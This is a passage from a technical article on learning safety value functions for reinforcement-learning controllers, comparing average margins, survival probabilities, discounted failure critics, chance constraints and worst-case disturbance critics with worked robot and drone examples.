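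A survival probability with no time limit has the same problem. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) points out that this probability is typically zero in every state unless some policy can make the system almost surely safe, so it cannot rank states. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz et al., 2026) reports a similar result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A critic trained on failures alone, with no discount, classified every test state as unsafe, although repeated simulation had shown that nearly a quarter of them were safe at the 99% level. The paper attributes this to the training targets, in which failure supplies the only fixed value. But a critic that had correctly learned the probability of never falling might give much the same result, so the experiment does not settle the cause.

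A survival probability needs a stated horizon. The discount supplies a random one, but it mixes up how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this point about a critic that estimates the discounted chance of a first violation. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away scores 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, and so does a 37% chance of failing on the next step. An operator would want to treat these differently, since the first leaves 100 steps to intervene.

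When the critic counts successes instead of failures, discounting makes its estimate cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* notes that its certified bound shrinks by a factor of γ for every step needed to reach the goal. At γ = 0.99, a success that is certain but 300 steps away would count as about 5%.

### What the scale of the margin does

The definition of failure determines where the margin is zero. The engineer chooses the scale on either side of zero, and this choice matters a great deal when the dynamics are random.

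Suppose the engineer multiplies every negative margin by a factor k and leaves the positive ones unchanged. In the first example, A's average becomes 1 − 0.9k, C's becomes 0.0495 − 0.1k and B's does not change. The table gives the undiscounted averages for three values of k, along with the result of setting every positive margin to zero.

| Action | Failures × 0.1 | Failures × 1 | Failures × 2 | Positive margins cut to 0 | Survival probability |
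|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.99 |

The order by average is A, C, B with shallow failures, A, B, C at the original scale, and B, C, A with doubled failures. Making failures 9% deeper is enough to put B ahead of A. The survival probabilities don't change, because they depend only on how many runs survive. The worst-case values of A and C double when the failures do, but their signs and order stay the same.

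An increasing function preserves which of two margins is lower, so applying it before or after taking a minimum or maximum gives the same result. With an average, the two results can differ. In the deterministic theory, only the discount does any averaging, so the scale of the margin hardly matters. An engineer who learned the method there may not think to check the scale when the dynamics are random.

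In the hazard example, the sign of the value also depends on the size of the margins. If the healthy margin is m and the failed margin is −d, the value is positive when (1−γ)m exceeds γεd. Changing the failed margin to −10 lowers the value at γ = 0.95 from 0.68 to −0.76. With a failed margin of −0.1, the value is still slightly above zero even at γ = 0.999.

Engineers often scale the safety signal for reasons unrelated to harm. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* includes a scaling function in g so that the margin matches the size of the task rewards. In the collision task of *λ-Reachability*, a humanoid robot has to avoid being hit by a ball, and the safety signal is the worst of three parts: balance, distance to the ball and contact. The contact part is 1 for any hit and −1 otherwise (positive means unsafe in this paper), so a light touch and a hard blow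 count the same. Both choices are reasonable for finding the sign of a worst moment, but the size of an average over random runs depends on these choices as much as on the danger.

Setting the positive side to zero can be a reasonable choice. In *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) recommend a margin of zero throughout the acceptable region if nobody prefers one acceptable trajectory to another, and a margin that grows towards the middle if it is better to stay well inside. For a room that should stay between 20 and 21 °C, they reward temperatures near 20.5 °C. For stormwater tanks, they use a flat zero, because using a tank's full capacity does no harm.

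In the three-action example, scoring every safe outcome as zero ranks the actions B, C, A, the same order as their survival probabilities. The average becomes minus the expected depth of failure. But then no state can have a positive value, and a threshold of zero would reject every action that has any chance of failure, so the engineer has to specify a tolerable expected depth of failure, in metres.

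Setting every failed margin to −1 as well removes the depth of failure from the average, which becomes minus the probability of failure. Chapman and colleagues use a two-valued margin like this to show that the older probabilistic definition of a safe set is a special case of their own.

A two-level margin also removes the error from the previous section, even if the system can recover after a failure. At an acceptable state, the cap is zero and no later value is higher than zero, so the minimum changes nothing. At a failed state, the present margin is the lowest possible, so the minimum returns it. Jensen's inequality therefore holds with equality, and V equals μ for any dynamics. Critics that learn a probability build on this fact, though most write their targets differently.

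### Severity, frequency and zero tolerance

The argument for using a margin instead of a probability is that some failures are worse than others. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a stormwater pond that overflows above five feet. A probability counts a pond that rises an inch over the edge the same as one that floods a street. The paper argues that distance from the boundary matters most when mild violations are inevitable and extreme ones must not happen, or when nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. If every affordable pond overflows a little in most years, every design has a failure probability near 1, and only the depth of the overflow can distinguish them.

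This argument supports keeping the margin more than it supports averaging it. Even with positive margins set to zero, a 1% chance of ending 10 metres inside a wall has the same average as ending 10 centimetres inside it every time. Anyone who cares about severity presumably minds the first more. Chapman and colleagues object to expectations in general because they do not describe the tail of a distribution, and instead use CVaR, the mean of the worst few outcomes. The plain average is easiest to defend when harm adds up in proportion to depth, as repair bills might, and the margin is in those units.

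Jang and colleagues call the probability of staying safe the most natural measure of safety. They object that existing critics produce scores that are not calibrated to this probability, which can make a policy needlessly cautious. A probability does not depend on the units of the margin, so two teams with different margin functions can compare results, and anyone can check it by counting runs. It also fits the way people usually write requirements. For example, a 5% chance constraint allows the robot to take B or C but not A.

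However, the probability doesn't depend on how deep a failure is. If C's rare failure were 1,000 metres deep instead of 10, C's score would still be 0.99. Computing the probability also requires knowing how the disturbances behave, and small errors add up over a long horizon. A drone with a true 1% chance of failing at each step survives 100 steps 37% of the time. If the engineer's simulator puts that chance at 0.5%, the critic learns a survival probability of 61%.

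For some failures, such as a collision with a person, an engineer may not want to accept any trade-off, and the worst-case value suits these cases. It requires a set of possible disturbances but not their probabilities. It also works over any horizon, because a state that is safe against every disturbance in the set stays safe forever under the right policy. Chapman and colleagues consider the approach appropriate when there is no probabilistic information about the disturbances and the resulting cautious policy is still useful.

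The worst case is often not useful. Chapman and colleagues object in the 2019 paper that disturbances are rarely adversarial, since most storms do not cause major floods. The hovering drone has a worst-case value of −1 whether its motor fails once in a hundred steps or once in a billion. In the first example, the worst case ranks C below A. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) adds that the worst case is sometimes impossible to specify precisely.

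Both difficulties appear in a test that Fontanari and colleagues borrow from earlier work on worst-case critics. The state is a single number x, which changes at each step by 0.01(x + u + w). The control u lies between −1 and 1, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, truncated to between −4 and 4. The task is to bring x into the strip between −2 and −1 without going below −2. If w is 4 at every step, even u = −1 gives a change of 0.01(x + 3), which is positive everywhere above the strip. So x moves away from the target, and the worst-case critic accepts no starting point outside the strip.

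At x = 0, though, full control moves x towards the strip on average, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt. The probability critic that Fontanari and colleagues trained for this system accepts a much larger region.

The cut-off at 4 is a choice, since a true Gaussian has no bound. If the noise is cut off at b instead, the control can overcome it from any starting point below 1 − b, provided that 1 − b is above −1. At b = 2 the worst-case critic still accepts nothing outside the strip. At b = 1.5 it accepts everything up to −0.5. The formal guarantee is as strong as before, but it assumes that the noise never exceeds 1.5, and a full Gaussian does so on about one step in fifteen.

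## Learning the probability of staying safe

A survival probability weights each disturbance by how often it occurs, so there is no need to choose where to cut off the noise. Estimating this probability requires a critic trained to predict it, because even a correct average margin gives only a weak bound on the probability.

### What an average margin implies

A run's minimum margin M never exceeds the present margin g(s), since the present state is part of the run. Suppose g(s) is positive. Then M is at most g(s) in a run that survives and below zero in a run that fails. Averaging over runs gives E[M] ≤ g(s) × P(M ≥ 0), so

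P(M ≥ 0) ≥ E[M] / g(s).

Suppose the braking robot is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, and its brakes have a 10% chance of slipping in the first second but always grip after that. It stops 1 metre short of the wall if they grip and 2 metres inside it if they slip, so E[M] is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The bound is 0.7/4, or 17.5%, while the true survival probability is 90%. On a dry floor the robot always stops in time, but the bound is still only 25%, because stopping uses 3 of the 4 metres. An engineer who knows that the robot can't stop more than 1 metre short may divide by 1 instead of 4, which raises the two bounds to 70% and 100%.

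A negative average gives a lower bound on the probability of failure. If no failure goes deeper than d, that probability is at least −E[M]/d. In the example with the pillar, the open floor and the wet patch, E[M] was −0.28 and the deepest failure was 1 metre, so at least 28% of runs must fail, and 40% actually do.

The first bound fails if the engineer uses the learned safety value in place of E[M]. At the pillar, the learned value and the present margin were both 0.2, so their ratio gives a survival probability of 1, but only 60% of runs survive. The derivation requires averaging numbers no larger than g(s), and the learned value averages larger ones. Dividing the learned value by the largest possible margin, as in the earlier bound V/L, is still valid and gives a lower bound of 20% here. A critic that tracks the running minimum estimates E[M] itself, so its output can be used in the first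 bound, which is tighter.

### The survival recursion

It is usually better to learn the probability directly. Fix a policy, and let p_t(s) be the probability that the system is acceptable now and stays so for the next t steps. Let 1[g(s) ≥ 0] be an indicator, equal to 1 if the state is acceptable and 0 if it has failed. Then

p_0(s) = 1[g(s) ≥ 0]

p_{t+1}(s) = 1[g(s) ≥ 0] × E[p_t(s')].

To survive t+1 steps, a run must be in an acceptable state now and then survive t steps from the next state. The probability of this is an indicator, 1 if the current state is acceptable and 0 otherwise, times the average probability of surviving t steps from the next state. The indicator doesn't depend on the next state, so it stays outside the average. The update takes no minimum, so it has no Jensen gap, and one sampled next state gives a target that is correct on average.

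Suppose now that the robot's brakes slip one time in ten at every step. Working backwards under full braking:

- Stopped at an acceptable distance, the robot is safe for ever, so the probability is 1.
- At 0 metres and 1 m/s, it stops in time only if the brakes grip, so the probability is 0.9.
- At 1 metre and 1 m/s, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.
- At 2 metres and 2 m/s, a slip leaves the robot touching the wall at 2 m/s, which is hopeless. The probability is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.
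- At 4 metres and 3 m/s, a slip is again hopeless, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.891 = 0.80.

Control theorists call this approach stochastic reachability. Fontanari and colleagues trace it to a 2008 paper by Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry and a 2010 paper by Summers and Lygeros, which added a target to reach. These methods solve the recursion over an explicit representation of the state space, usually a grid, so they become impractical in high dimensions, as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does. To find the highest survival probability that any policy can achieve, they average the survival probability over next states for each action and take the maximum. Q-learning can estimate the same maximum from sampled transitions.

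*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) derives the same quantity differently. It adds a variable x to the state, which is 1 until the first failure and 0 afterwards, and assigns a cost of x to every unsafe state. Only the first unsafe state adds to the total, so a run's total cost is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost is the probability of failure. The variable x plays the same role as the running minimum z in the average-margin critic, but it has only two possible values. Once x is 0, the remaining cost is always 0, so the critic only has to learn the values for x = 1. A probability critic therefore doesn't need the extra input that an average-margin critic does.

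### Choosing a horizon

Dropping the time limit gives p(s) = 1[g(s) ≥ 0] × E[p(s')]. Like the undiscounted margin recursion, this equation no longer determines the probability of staying safe, because p = 0 everywhere solves it for any system.

The other fault, which appeared with the hovering drone, is that the true probability of staying safe forever is often zero. Suppose that from every acceptable state the system has at least a probability ε > 0 of failing within the next n steps. Then the probability of surviving kn steps is at most (1−ε)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. Persistent Gaussian noise often has this effect, because an unlucky sequence of disturbances can push the system out of any bounded region.

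The most direct remedy is to keep the time limit and give the critic the number of remaining steps as an input. Anyone can then check its output by counting how many runs stay safe for that many steps. However, the output doesn't account for anything after the last step. At 9 metres and 5 m/s, the braking robot passes through 5, 2, 0 and −1 metres, so its probability of surviving three steps is 1 and its probability of surviving four is 0. The time limit therefore has to be longer than the time between the last chance to prevent a failure and the failure itself.

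The probability of staying safe also depends on the horizon. If the risk per step is constant, a system that survives 100 steps 99.9% of the time survives 10,000 steps only about 90% of the time.

### Discounting the failure indicator

A discount removes the time limit and still leaves only one solution. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use this remedy in a method they call SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. With I(s) equal to 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, their critic satisfies

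Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s',a')].

Here a higher critic value means more danger. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* proves that an equation of this kind has one bounded solution, the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the first violation and a run without a violation counts as zero. The critic's value is therefore lower than the probability of future failure unless every failure is immediate, although Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as estimating that probability.

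The discounted value still gives an upper limit on the probability of failing within a fixed number of steps. Every run that fails within H steps has a discounted value of at least γ^H, and Q is the average over runs, so the probability of failing within H steps is at most Q/γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and a critic value of 0.05, the limit is 13.7% over 100 steps. Over 300 steps it exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

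In SQRL, the robot first practises in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and learns a task policy and the safety critic together. Then it learns a harder task while the critic blocks any action whose value exceeds a threshold ε. If all the sampled actions are blocked, the robot takes the one with the lowest value.

The critic's estimate depends on its training data. If it learned from the whole training history, it would rate a careful action early on as dangerous because reckless actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on recent runs in which the critic filtered the actions. The value then describes the filtered policy, which changes whenever the critic does. Fontanari and colleagues object to this circularity when the aim is to compute a set of safe states.

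The safety proof for SQRL assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover every state and action of the later task, and that every safe state offers a safe action. It also assumes that any possible transition into a failed state has a probability above ε, which excludes rare failures. With ε = 0.05, a motor that cuts out one step in a hundred breaks this assumption, and risks of this size accumulate over a long run.

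The experiments covered three simulated tasks. In the first, a point with noisy movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a long detour. SQRL failed in about 1% of runs while learning the new task. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s learned to run at 0.4 m/s. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time, and with the same algorithm but no safety critic, it fell about three times as often. In the third, a five-fingered hand rotated a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the version without a safety critic performed the task better.

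In the lava task, a threshold of 0.2 sent the robot across the bridge and a threshold of 0.05 sent it around. This shows that the threshold controls caution, but not that a threshold of 0.05 produces a 5% failure rate. The researchers also tuned ε and γ for each task during practice.

### Measuring how fast survival decays

Another remedy accepts that the survival probability falls to zero and measures how it falls. Consider a car that is either in the centre of its lane or at the edge. From the centre, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.4 and leaves the road with probability 0.1. The survival recursion gives these values:

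| Steps | Survival from the centre | Survival from the edge | Edge divided by centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.860 | 0.869 |
| 10 | 0.882 | 0.753 | 0.854 |
| 100 | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.854 |

Both probabilities tend to zero, but they soon settle into a pattern. Each further step multiplies both by 0.985, and the edge's probability stays at 85% of the centre's. In general, for large t,

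p_t(s) ≈ c × φ(s) × λ^t.

λ is the dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the probability of survival shrinks at each step in the long run, and φ is the dominant eigenfunction, which gives the relative safety of each state. The constant c is the same for all states. Jang and colleagues built EigenSafe on this approximation, using λ to judge a whole policy, φ to compare states, and a version of φ that also takes the action as input to compare actions.

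The scale of φ is arbitrary, chosen so that its largest value is 1, so the edge's score of 0.854 is not a probability. Converting a score into a probability also requires λ, c and a horizon long enough for the pattern to have settled.

The theory assumes that the system can get from any acceptable state to any other without failing. A robot that stops permanently violates this assumption. Its λ is 1, and it has more than one dominant eigenfunction because standing at 1 metre and standing at 2 metres are separate permanent states.

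To learn the score and λ from data, Jang and colleagues take each recorded transition and penalise the squared difference between the next score and λ times the present score. After a failure, the next score counts as 0. A second penalty holds the largest score at 1, since scores of zero everywhere would otherwise fit perfectly. Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the equation, so Jang and colleagues rely on the method's resemblance to power iteration, which repeatedly applies the recursion and rescales the result until only the slowest-decaying pattern remains. In the lane example, the competing pattern shrinks to 31% of its size at every step, so it disappears quickly.

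Their first experiments trained policies on four simulated tasks: a running robot that had to keep its body low, a hopping robot that had to keep its body high, a lunar lander with limits on its speed, angle and position, and a walking robot that had to balance a ball on a plate. Training maximised reward while keeping λ above a target close to 1. The researchers enforced this by requiring the average next score at each step to be at least the target times the present score. EigenSafe balanced reward and the number of steps before failure better than the three methods it was compared with, one of which ignored safety. Each result came from four training seeds, with five test runs at each of the last three evaluations.

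They attribute the advantage to a more accurate assessment of safety, but the experiments measured rewards and episode lengths and did not compare the learned scores with observed survival frequencies.

In a second experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling or hitting anything. A policy learned to imitate 353 human-operated runs, 203 of which had failed. At each step it proposed 50 actions, EigenSafe scored them, and the arm took the one ranked tenth. Taking higher-ranked actions generally led to more successes, except for the top-ranked action. The researchers explain that the highest score often goes to an action unlike anything in the data, where the critic's estimate is unreliable. Taking the tenth-ranked action outperformed a policy trained only on successful runs. In one run, the score dropped when the gripper grasped the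 bowl poorly, before any almonds fell.

The 20 runs per setting are enough to show a trend but too few to establish a high survival probability. Even if all 20 succeed, the true rate could be as low as about 84% at 95% confidence.

### Ending the run at a target

Many tasks finish, and a critic can make use of that. The braking robot's 80% was a probability with no time limit, and it was not zero because the robot eventually stood still and was no longer at risk. Fontanari and colleagues call a critic of this kind a probabilistic value function. It estimates the probability of reaching a target set before entering a failure set. For a recorded transition from x to x', its training target is

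- 0 if x has failed,
- 1 if x is in the target set,
- V(x') otherwise.

Values of 0 and 1 now spread backwards from the two ways a run can end, reaching the target or failing. The solution is unique as long as every run eventually ends in one of these ways, which would not hold if the robot could wander forever. Each recorded run has a time limit, but this does not limit the horizon of the value, because the update for the last transition still uses the critic's own estimate.

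The value doesn't account for anything that happens after the system reaches the target. Success means lasting safety if the target is a state the system can hold, such as a standstill, but a system that crosses a finish line may fail soon afterwards.

The policy stays fixed. The program runs it from random states, stores the transitions, and fits a network of five layers with 256 units each by minimizing squared error. This method needs no model of the dynamics or description of the noise. A second, slowly updated copy of the network supplies V(x') to keep training stable. The network's output is unbounded, so only the training targets keep it between 0 and 1.

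### Testing the probability against repeated runs

The main comparison was with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning, a critic trained against an opponent that picks harmful disturbances from a bounded set. Both critics evaluated the same policy on each task.

The first task was a race between two quadrotors, with a 12-number state. One drone had to overtake the other and get through a gate first while staying out of its rival's airflow. The rival headed straight for the gate, with a random error of up to 2 m/s² in its acceleration. The policy came from the adversarial method. In the second task, the hopping robot had to pass the 50-metre mark on its track without falling, while its velocity changed randomly by up to 0.15 m/s. The adversarial method struggled to learn a policy here, so the researchers gave both critics a walking policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and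 the adversarial method learned only the disturbances and the critic.

To get ground-truth labels, Fontanari and colleagues took 1,000 states for each system and ran the policy 4,000 times from each one. They then computed a 99.5% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for proportions near 0 or 1, for each state's success rate. They labeled a state successful if the whole interval was at or above 99%, and unsuccessful if the whole interval was below 99%. This meant that a successful state had at most 22 failures and an unsuccessful one had at least 58. States in between, which made up less than 4.5% of cases in every experiment, were treated as unclear and left out of the scores.

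A critic can miss an alarm by passing an unsuccessful state or raise a false alarm by rejecting a successful one. The probability critic passed states with a value of at least 0.99, and the adversarial critic passed states with a value of at least 0.

In the drone race, over three training seeds, the probability critic missed far fewer alarms than the adversarial critic and raised somewhat fewer false ones. The adversarial critic could match it on missed alarms only with a threshold above 0.1, which raised its false alarm rate above 6%. In the hopping task, the probability critic raised almost no false alarms. The adversarial critic's median rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher, although the best runs of the two methods were nearly equal.

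The theory predicts the false alarms, since a worst-case critic should reject a state even if only a very unlikely sequence of disturbances would cause failure from it. The missed alarms mean that training had not found the worst case, because a correct worst-case critic would pass only states from which no allowed disturbance causes failure. The researchers give the same explanation for the hopping robot. The experiment compares two trained networks by a probabilistic standard, so it does not show whether an exact worst-case value would be a better choice for a given machine.

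The probability critic took about 2.8 hours to compute for the drones, compared with 53 minutes for the adversarial critic. For the hopping robot it took 8.5 hours, compared with 6 minutes, partly because the adversarial method did not have to learn a policy there. Giving the adversarial method more time did not improve its results.

The hopping-robot critic that rejected every state had no target set, so V = 0 everywhere satisfies its update with no error, whatever the robot does. The test counted only falls within 500 steps. A robot with a constant risk of 2 in 100,000 per step would pass it 99% of the time and still fall eventually. Because the critic rejected every state, it was right about the 74.6% that were truly unsafe, and its overall accuracy would have looked respectable even though it was useless.

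### From a critic's threshold to a run's success rate

The last experiment used this critic in a safety filter. The task policy had learned to hop fast in training without disturbances, and the fallback policy had learned to hop more cautiously in training with them. The critic estimated the fallback's chance of success. At every step, the filter simulated the next state 100 times, averaged the critic's values, and switched to the fallback if the average fell below 0.99. The robot had to cover 6 metres, starting from a state where the critic's estimate was above 99%. The table gives the number of successes out of 100, as the mean and standard deviation across 11 seeds.

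| Largest disturbance (m/s) | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1 ± 1.6 | 97.1 ± 5.2 |
| 0.15 | 97.2 ± 4.2 | 90.8 ± 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 91.0 ± 8.3 | 83.1 ± 10.0 |

The critic had trained only with disturbances up to 0.15 m/s. The filter helped at every level, including 0.20 m/s, but its success rate was below the 99% threshold at 0.15 m/s (97.2%) and 0.20 m/s (91.0%). Fontanari and colleagues believe that the fast policy visited states unlike those in the training data.

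With 11 seeds, the average at 0.15 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so random variation could account for much of that shortfall. It is harder to explain the spread between seeds this way. If every run had the same 97.2% chance, the count out of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the observed standard deviation was 4.2. Some seeds did much worse than others, which fits a critic that is badly wrong in a few situations better than one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

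But a filter like this could allow too much risk even with a perfect critic. Suppose the fallback always succeeds from open floor and succeeds nine times in ten from a wet patch. At each step on the open floor, the task policy has a 10% chance of entering the patch. The average next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the filter allows the step. It keeps allowing the same step until the robot enters the patch, where the fallback takes over. Every check gave 99%, but a long run succeeds only about 90% of the time because the threshold limits the risk at each step, and these risks add up.

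A stricter rule avoids this. If the filter allows an action only when the average next value is at least the present value V(s), the value can't fall on average during the run. With an exact critic, the value at the end of the run is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, so the probability of success is at least the value at the start. For example, a run that starts at 99% succeeds at least 99% of the time. However, the filter also blocks any step that is even slightly riskier than the fallback's behaviour.

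Huh and Yang relax a rule of this kind while a policy is still learning. If the tolerated failure probability is 5% and a state's current failure probability is 3%, the margin is two percentage points. Dividing this margin by the expected number of remaining steps, say 100, allows 0.02 percentage points of extra risk per step. They use the smallest such allowance over all states that already meet the tolerance. If the estimates are exact, each new policy keeps the failure probability within the tolerance from those states, and the set never shrinks. They explore with the least safe policy that the rule allows, to learn about states near the border of this set. For large problems with neural networks, they replace the rule with a penalty that discourages violations but does not rule them out.

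### Chance-constrained training

A filter adds safety to a policy that doesn't account for it. Training can instead include a chance constraint, which maximizes reward while keeping the probability of failure over a whole run below δ. Most safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost rather than the probability of failure. Each unsafe step has a cost, and the average total per run must stay below a budget. The two requirements can rank policies in opposite orders, as three driving policies with runs of 100 steps illustrate.

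| Policy | Unsafe steps per run, on average | Runs with at least one unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the kerb for one step in every run | 1 | 100% |
| Leaves the road in 1 run in 100, for 50 steps | 0.5 | 1% |
| Clips the kerb for one step in 1 run in 25 | 0.04 | 4% |

All three policies meet a budget of one unsafe step per run, including the one that fails every time. Only the other two meet a 5% chance constraint. Published budgets can be much looser. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses a budget of 25 units of cost per episode in its benchmark tests, so a policy could violate the safety condition in every episode and still meet the budget.

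A tight enough budget does guarantee the chance constraint. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of δ steps per run keeps the failure probability at most δ. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) state this result in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the converse is false, since a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the budget. The second driving policy has the lowest failure probability of the three, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run and so fails a budget of 0.05. A designer who uses the budget therefore gives up some reward that the chance constraint would have allowed. Chen et al. show that this loss is at most about δ times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much reward is lost per unit of tightening the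 constraint.

Training with the chance constraint itself requires its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy to raise its survival probability. In the simplest estimate, a run contributes the usual policy-gradient term if every step was safe and nothing if any step was unsafe. Early in training, most runs fail, so this estimate gives almost no guidance on safety. Chen and colleagues improve on it by multiplying two factors at each step. The first is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise, and the second is the probability that the run will stay safe from the next step on, which a survival critic estimates from the state and action. A run that fails at step 80 then contributes information from the steps before the failure.

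The algorithm also adjusts the weight on safety. After each run, the weight falls by δ times a step size if the run was safe and rises by 1−δ times the step size if it wasn't. With δ = 0.05, one failure cancels out 19 safe runs, so the weight stops drifting when about one run in 20 fails. The guarantees apply to averages over all of training, and they assume that the program almost fully solves for the best policy at every update, whereas in practice it takes a single gradient step. The policy at the end of training therefore still needs to be tested separately.

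Some requirements concern an accumulated total, such as the overload that a power system absorbs in a day. The chance constraint then limits the probability that the total exceeds a budget. Limiting the average total doesn't enforce this, because a policy that costs 1 in every run has the same average as one that costs 100 in one run out of 100 and 0 in the rest. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) adds the remaining budget b and the time step to the state. The probability of exceeding the budget from (s, b) is the average of that probability over next states, with b reduced by the current step's cost. At the final step, it is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding can raise the computed probability but never lower it.

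The transition probabilities are unknown in practice, so Lu and Yi estimate them from samples of each state and action. At each step of the recursion, they use the most harmful probabilities that are still plausible given the samples. With high probability, this gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget that holds for all the policies they consider at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The method requires finite sets of states and actions, and it assumes that a separate program can find the best policy among those that pass. The number of samples needed to certify that a policy is safe grows with the inverse square of the gap between its failure probability and the limit, so with a 5% limit, certifying a policy that fails 4.5% of the time takes about four times as much data as certifying one that fails 4% of the time.

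## Guarding against the worst disturbance

An engineer who can't say how often gusts come or how long they last may still know that they never exceed a certain speed. That limit is enough to train a worst-case critic. The training treats the disturbance as an opponent who picks the most harmful value d from a stated set D at every step:

V(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s,a,d)) }.

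Here f(s,a,d) is the next state, given the state, action and disturbance. The update does not average over next states, so it has no Jensen gap. It is still a contraction, because taking a minimum over d cannot increase the largest difference between two value estimates. As γ approaches 1, its solution approaches the worst-case value. At lower γ the value is too high, as it was for the braking robot. Control theorists call the undiscounted version the Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games in the 1950s.

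### Who moves first

In the robust update, the controller commits to an action and the opponent then responds. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives an example where this order matters a great deal. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s and steers at up to 1.25 radians per second, but at any step the disturbance may reverse the steering.

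Let c be the rate at which the car's safety value changes with its heading. Steering at rate a changes the value at the rate c × a, or −c × a if the opponent reverses it. If the controller commits first, the opponent always picks the harmful sign, so any turn lowers the value at the rate |c| × |a| and the best action is to drive straight. If the opponent had to commit first, the controller would steer whichever way helped and raise the value at the rate 1.25 × |c|. A car heading for an obstacle may therefore be unable to avoid it when the controller commits first, but safe when the opponent does.

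The value is never higher when the opponent replies to the controller's action than when the controller replies to the opponent's. The first value is the right one for a controller that can't measure the disturbance before acting, such as a drone that detects a gust only after the gust has moved it. A car whose camera shows a wet patch ahead has that information before it acts, but if the state leaves out the wet patch, the critic will label situations unsafe that the car could handle.

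*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) defines a state as safe if a single control policy avoids failure against every disturbance policy. Having a different policy that works against each disturbance would not be enough, because the robot doesn't know which disturbance it will face.

### Why random noise cannot play the opponent

Adding noise to the simulator may not produce the worst disturbances during training, because random shifts rarely push hard in the same direction for long. Suppose a drone hovers 0.9 metres from a wall. Every second the wind shifts it by a random distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the drone can correct by up to 0.2 metres. Let D contain all shifts of up to three standard deviations, or 0.3 metres. If an opponent pushes the drone 0.3 metres towards the wall every second and the drone recovers 0.2, it moves 0.1 metres closer each second. After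 ten seconds it is 0.1 metres inside the wall.

To match this, random noise would have to push the drone in the same direction by more than three standard deviations ten times in a row. One such push has a probability of 0.00135, so ten in a row have a probability of about 2×10⁻²⁹. Gentler sequences can also crash the drone, but together they do so in fewer than one run in 10¹⁶. Over ten seconds, the expected minimum margin is therefore 0.90 metres, while the worst-case margin is −0.1 metres. Even if the ten-push crash were a kilometre deep, it would lower the average by only 2×10⁻²⁶ metres.

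Drawing several next states and keeping the one with the lowest value gets closer to the worst case. But the largest of ten normal draws averages only about 1.5 standard deviations, a push of 0.15 metres, which the drone can correct. Raising that average to three standard deviations takes about 500 draws per transition.

Hsu and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated race car with a five-dimensional state, small enough for a grid solver to find the true worst disturbance. They trained one controller with disturbances drawn uniformly from the allowed set and another against a learned opponent, then tested both against the solver's disturbance. As the allowed disturbances grew, the controller trained on random draws quickly lost the ability to stay safe, while the one trained against the strongest opponent performed nearly as well as the solver's controller.

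The figure of 2×10⁻²⁹ also holds only if each push is independent of the last, as simulator noise usually is. But a real gust of wind that lasts ten seconds pushes the same way ten times, and such a gust may happen every winter. The robust update does not require independence, which is perhaps the best practical reason to use it.

### What the bound leaves out

The worst-case claim covers only disturbances inside D, and Gaussian noise is more likely to leave D at some point in a longer run. If D extends to three standard deviations, a single shift falls outside it with probability 0.0027. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability that at least one shift falls outside D is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 93%.

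| Limit of D, in standard deviations | Correction the drone needs to hold its position | Chance of a shift outside D in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 m per second | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.3 m per second | 93% |
| 4 | 0.4 m per second | 6% |
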